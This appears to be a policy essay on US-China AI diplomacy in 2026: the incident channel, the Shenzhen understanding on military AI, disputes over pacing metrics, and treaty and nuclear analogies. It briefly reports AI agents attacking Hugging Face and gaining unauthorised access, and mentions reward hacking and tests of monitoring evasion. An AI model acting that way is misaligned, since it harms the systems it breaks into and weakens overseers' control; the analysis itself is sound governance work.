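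An official worried about AI might still race to develop it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states signing an agreement fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and have similar views of its economic benefits. This assumption is reasonable for states already willing to negotiate, but it doesn't explain how they would come to share those beliefs.

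In the models, each country also acts as one person with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party faces an election every four years, which may favour policies that are bad for the country in the long run. Companies have their own reasons to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they have less reason for caution than a government that counted everyone's losses.

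Leaders may also value winning differently from their citizens, so a treaty that suits a country may fail if it doesn't suit its leaders. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that a leader might see superintelligence as a chance to escape ageing and live almost indefinitely. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup has a similar weakness, because the people deciding whether to race might be the ones who would gain power from a coup.

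Finally, a state may cheat in secret. In the middle zone of Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain restraint only if each learns of the other's progress quickly enough, because a long delay lets a cheat build up a large lead. In Gan's more encouraging example, a state that expects to gain 3.2 from a secret advance, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and responds, will keep the agreement if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%. But at 32%, a state that cheated anyway would still escape timely discovery about two times in three, so deterring cheating doesn't make its rival safe.

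Inspections could add to the danger by revealing states' capabilities, since rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model take more risks when they know how capable they all are. But an agreement requires each state to know whether the other is racing, so inspectors would ideally report what a laboratory is doing without revealing how close it is to success. That may be hard when the evidence for both is in the same training records.

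## What rival states have agreed, and what stands in the way

A government can regulate its own AI companies but not a rival's. To protect itself from accidents in a rival's laboratories, it needs some influence over what those laboratories do, and unless it is willing to use force, it has to get that influence by agreement. Concern for national security can therefore lead to international cooperation.

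In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They also agreed, less formally, to keep people involved in major military decisions, but neither agreed to slow AI development.

### Which threats the two sides share

Rival states can agree most easily about a threat when each is safer if the other handles it well. Loss of control is such a threat, because if Chinese developers get better at containing their AI agents, Americans are safer too, and China loses nothing. Private attackers also threaten both countries, since a terrorist group with an engineered virus would endanger everyone, wherever it got its AI.

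Espionage and military advantage are different because one state's gain is the other's loss, as when one steals the other's AI model. Under an agreement not to steal, each government would give up something it wants and would gain by secretly breaking its promise.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify as a shared threat. Washington and Beijing would both like to stop criminals from shutting down hospitals. But the Chinese group that used Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 was state-sponsored, and Beijing would hardly have warned Washington about it. The victim of an attack may also be unable to tell whether it was deliberate. If runaway AI agents attacked from a rival's servers, a quick call from that rival might prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered an attack could make the same call and claim the attack was an accident.

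American and Chinese officials began with the threats they share. Before the two presidents met in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

### The September agreement

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

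*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements on AI, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither government defined an incident, which matters more than the difference in wording. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be, or what each side would tell the other. The White House also didn't say which agency would take calls about one.

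On 10 November, Bessent described somewhat broader aims for the dialogue, which were to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could do more good than a warning channel, because better tests can prevent accidents, but each government would have to reveal more about how it works.

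Some American experts think the two countries may not be able to go much further for now. VOA quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic short-term goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks.

The military talks have at least continued. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

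### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff (2026) also reports the Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

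Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's but much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. The main evidence for a military understanding is therefore a television interview with an American official. If Bessent's account is right, the understanding extends one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

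This agreement concerns military power, where rivals usually find it hard to cooperate. But a war that began because a computer misread a radar image would hurt both countries, so each benefits if the other's officers check what their machines recommend. Both countries also gave up very little by making the promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. One commander might approve every strike, while another approves a week of strikes in advance, and both could claim to be involved.

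Checking compliance would be even harder than defining it. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer studied a target for ten minutes or approved the strike with a quick click. An army could record each approval, but it would have to let its rival read the records, which would reveal how it fights.

### Why neither government will slow down

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), but the American and Chinese governments did not.

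Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive. After Xi's visit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the US lead over China at one to two years and told reporters he was "not looking to open it up".

At the UN, Trump had defended the economic growth that AI would bring. This time his reason was the lead over China, so cheaper safety measures would probably not have changed his mind. A lead can also leave room for caution, as Aschenbrenner argued. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the American advantage is large enough for companies to take reasonable precautions.

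The Chinese foreign ministry said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development. Amodei had given Chinese officials a reason for suspicion because, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes, he also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten its controls on exports to China.

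China rejected the slowdown but not the worry behind it. A day after his remark about fear-mongering, the spokesman Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that China wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. Chinese authorities had just published a new version of their AI safety framework. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that officials have also visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, which suggests that the government does not object to all restraint.

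Amodei doesn't favour a pause either. He calls it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. That question is worth asking of Trump and Xi too, because leaders who refuse to stop alone might still accept a joint halt if they believed the other side's promise.

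### What the incident channel still needs

Governments can share through the channel only what they know, and at present they may not know much. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Companies that signed the White House accord promised to find and fix security problems, but did not promise to report them to a regulator. An administration body called the Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report incidents, but someone else would have to make reporting compulsory.

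Chinese officials have more power over companies, but Lee and Hedlin note that several agencies share that power. China has no central body for AI safety like the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many of its best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or records.

Incidents also have to be detected quickly. OpenAI took almost two weeks to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials could not have called Beijing in that time, because they would not have known about the attack. A duty to report incidents would therefore need to include monitoring for them.

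The two governments must also choose a threshold for reporting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

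These thresholds would produce very different channels. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese university's computers and copied some files but did no damage. If only serious harm had to be reported, Washington would say nothing, and Chinese investigators who later found traces of the break-in might conclude that American spies were responsible. The lower threshold seems better at preventing misunderstandings, though officials would have to handle many minor reports.

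It would also give away more, because a useful report might reveal a weakness in a company's safeguards or an unpatched software flaw. Triolo thinks the channel could work even in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could start with a short notice that an incident has happened and that the affected country is not under attack, and share the technical details later.

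American companies are at least setting up some of the necessary oversight. In early December the signatories of the White House accord gave themselves until the end of the month to set up the internal safety teams and hire the outside auditors they had promised, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. They are also due to agree on minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January 2027. For China, Lee and Hedlin suggest building on a framework from the developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia. The framework sorts models into those safe to release in full, those that need a staged release or restricted access, and those that developers should withhold until they have been reviewed.

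### Choosing something to limit

Besides reports, an agreement to slow AI down would require the parties to agree on what to measure and how high it may go. American companies began arguing about this in November 2026, and their dispute shows how hard it is to agree even without a hostile government involved.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt shared limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He suggested basing the limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts.

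On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

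IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability index is Anthropic's version of a score developed by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If laboratories had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, the limit would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the reward used in reinforcement learning is flawed, a model can learn to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want.

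He preferred a combination of measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors who work inside the companies. He also suggested waiting a while before using a new model to build its successor. A combination would be harder to cheat than a single number, but it would give rivals more to argue about.

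Trust is a problem whichever measure states choose. OpenAI's loss figures come from tests on its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

Anthropic says it delayed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company can confirm this, because nobody outside saw the original schedule. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because it disclosed a delay in its share prospectus and could face legal trouble for a false statement there. Two rival governments have no court that could punish either of them for lying about a training schedule, so they would need inspectors.

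### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose a way to make such inspections possible. They describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more dangerous AI while keeping existing safe uses available.

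The proposed treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations. Members would track AI chips and put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on larger clusters, which are harder to hide.

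A limit on calculations avoids one of the problems Kaplan found with loss, because reinforcement learning also needs chips. But better training methods would weaken the limit, as they weaken chip controls. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer. The treaty's limit is 10^24 calculations.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This would be the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher doesn't need a data centre to develop new ideas. They accept that new methods could undermine the treaty and that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

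The treaty would also need a response to cheating. The incident channel can survive without penalties because a government that hides an accident gains little beyond avoiding embarrassment, but one that secretly breaks a limit on training might gain a lasting military advantage. The other members would have to discover the violation early and respond quickly, for example by cutting off trade or resuming their own development. Sabotage is another possibility, but it could start the conflict the treaty was supposed to prevent.

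American chip controls could be a useful penalty for cheating, since China still wants computing power that it can't make at home. But a penalty discourages cheating only if it isn't already in force, and the United States restricts chips now whether or not China behaves cautiously. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but that would give China the means to build more powerful AI.

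### What nuclear history suggests

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in the history of nuclear technology. Both technologies could cause harm on a huge scale, and both give competing states a common interest in avoiding disaster. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and advanced AI needs specialized chips, so governments can try to control these physical inputs instead of the knowledge.

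In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials for atomic bombs and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warn that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. The Global Times' reaction to Amodei fits that warning. China has little reason to accept a freeze while it is behind, especially if the freeze comes with tighter chip controls.

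The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful. Boudreaux and colleagues think it became possible only because the superpowers could already destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They don't expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. The United States and China may therefore find it easier to keep dangerous models away from terrorists than to limit their own models.

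Hatz also lists ways the comparison fails. AI is useful throughout the economy, so limiting it does more economic harm than limiting warheads. Private companies do most AI development. AI is harder to detect than a nuclear programme, it changes faster, and experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. Leaders using the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 knew whether they had launched a missile, but a leader using the AI channel may not know what a company's agents have done.

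Even safety cooperation has limits. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more trust sharing it required, because helping a rival use it could expose secrets. Ways of controlling AI are very complex, and engineers may not be able to explain them without revealing how the model works.

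Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's approval, offer a more recent comparison. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the rules, and that governments haven't decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

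The Geneva process is slow but will at least produce a text, which Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen did not. An agreement on frontier AI needs both speed and detail. Rules that took 15 years to write would cover models that nobody uses any more, and it is hard to show that a state has broken a promise whose terms are undefined.

### How security concerns get in the way

A new American chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using data centres abroad to run chips they couldn't import. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions the tighter restrictions alongside the presidents' agreement on AI safety.

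From an American point of view, the two policies are consistent. Talks are meant to reduce the risk of accidents, while chip controls are meant to limit Chinese military power and give American companies more time to be careful. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Chinese officials, however, may see only a rival that asks for trust while trying to hold China back.

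The controls could also make a later treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can track chips most easily when a few companies make them all. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, the United States will have less control over the supply, and inspectors will have to count chips from factories that China may not want to open to them.

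Classified testing is another obstacle. Bessent wants to exchange testing methods with China, but the US government uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as dangerous, and it has not published its framework for reviewing them. The two countries can't share a threshold while the US keeps its own secret. Officials could publish which abilities they test for and what result would stop a release, while keeping the test questions secret. Lee and Hedlin want the White House to publish the framework and make it binding.

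Secrecy may also protect less than officials hope. Hatz cites work by Toby Ord on the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its strict security. Ord concludes that even similar security would not keep AI rivals far behind, so a government shouldn't put off safety research until just before it builds the most powerful systems. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage a government's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires.

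Security measures can shut out allies as well as rivals. The June export controls on Anthropic's models applied to foreigners from allied countries. A similar order could stop Britain's AI Security Institute from testing American models unless Washington made an exception. An ally that can't examine a model has to rely on American assurances about it and will have little to contribute to an international standard.

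### From Miami to Manchester

Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December (АиФ, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an AI agreement in time for the Manchester summit in November 2027.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

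IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" under which humans stay in control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and the public shares the benefits. Incident reports would supply information that the channel between the United States and China now lacks. The institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami summit.

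The summit may not achieve much. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, describes an American administration that resists international regulation. According to the article, Burnham will probably begin with private talks instead of a public push in Miami. One person familiar with the British discussions suggested something like a "coalition of the willing", in which interested countries would go first.

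Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both the United States and China to join a compact on AI safety. Most of the companies that build the most capable models are American or Chinese, and they could ignore a compact that their governments had not joined. A smaller group of countries could still agree on how to report incidents and test models, and the larger powers could then adopt those methods. Britain also has some direct influence because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.
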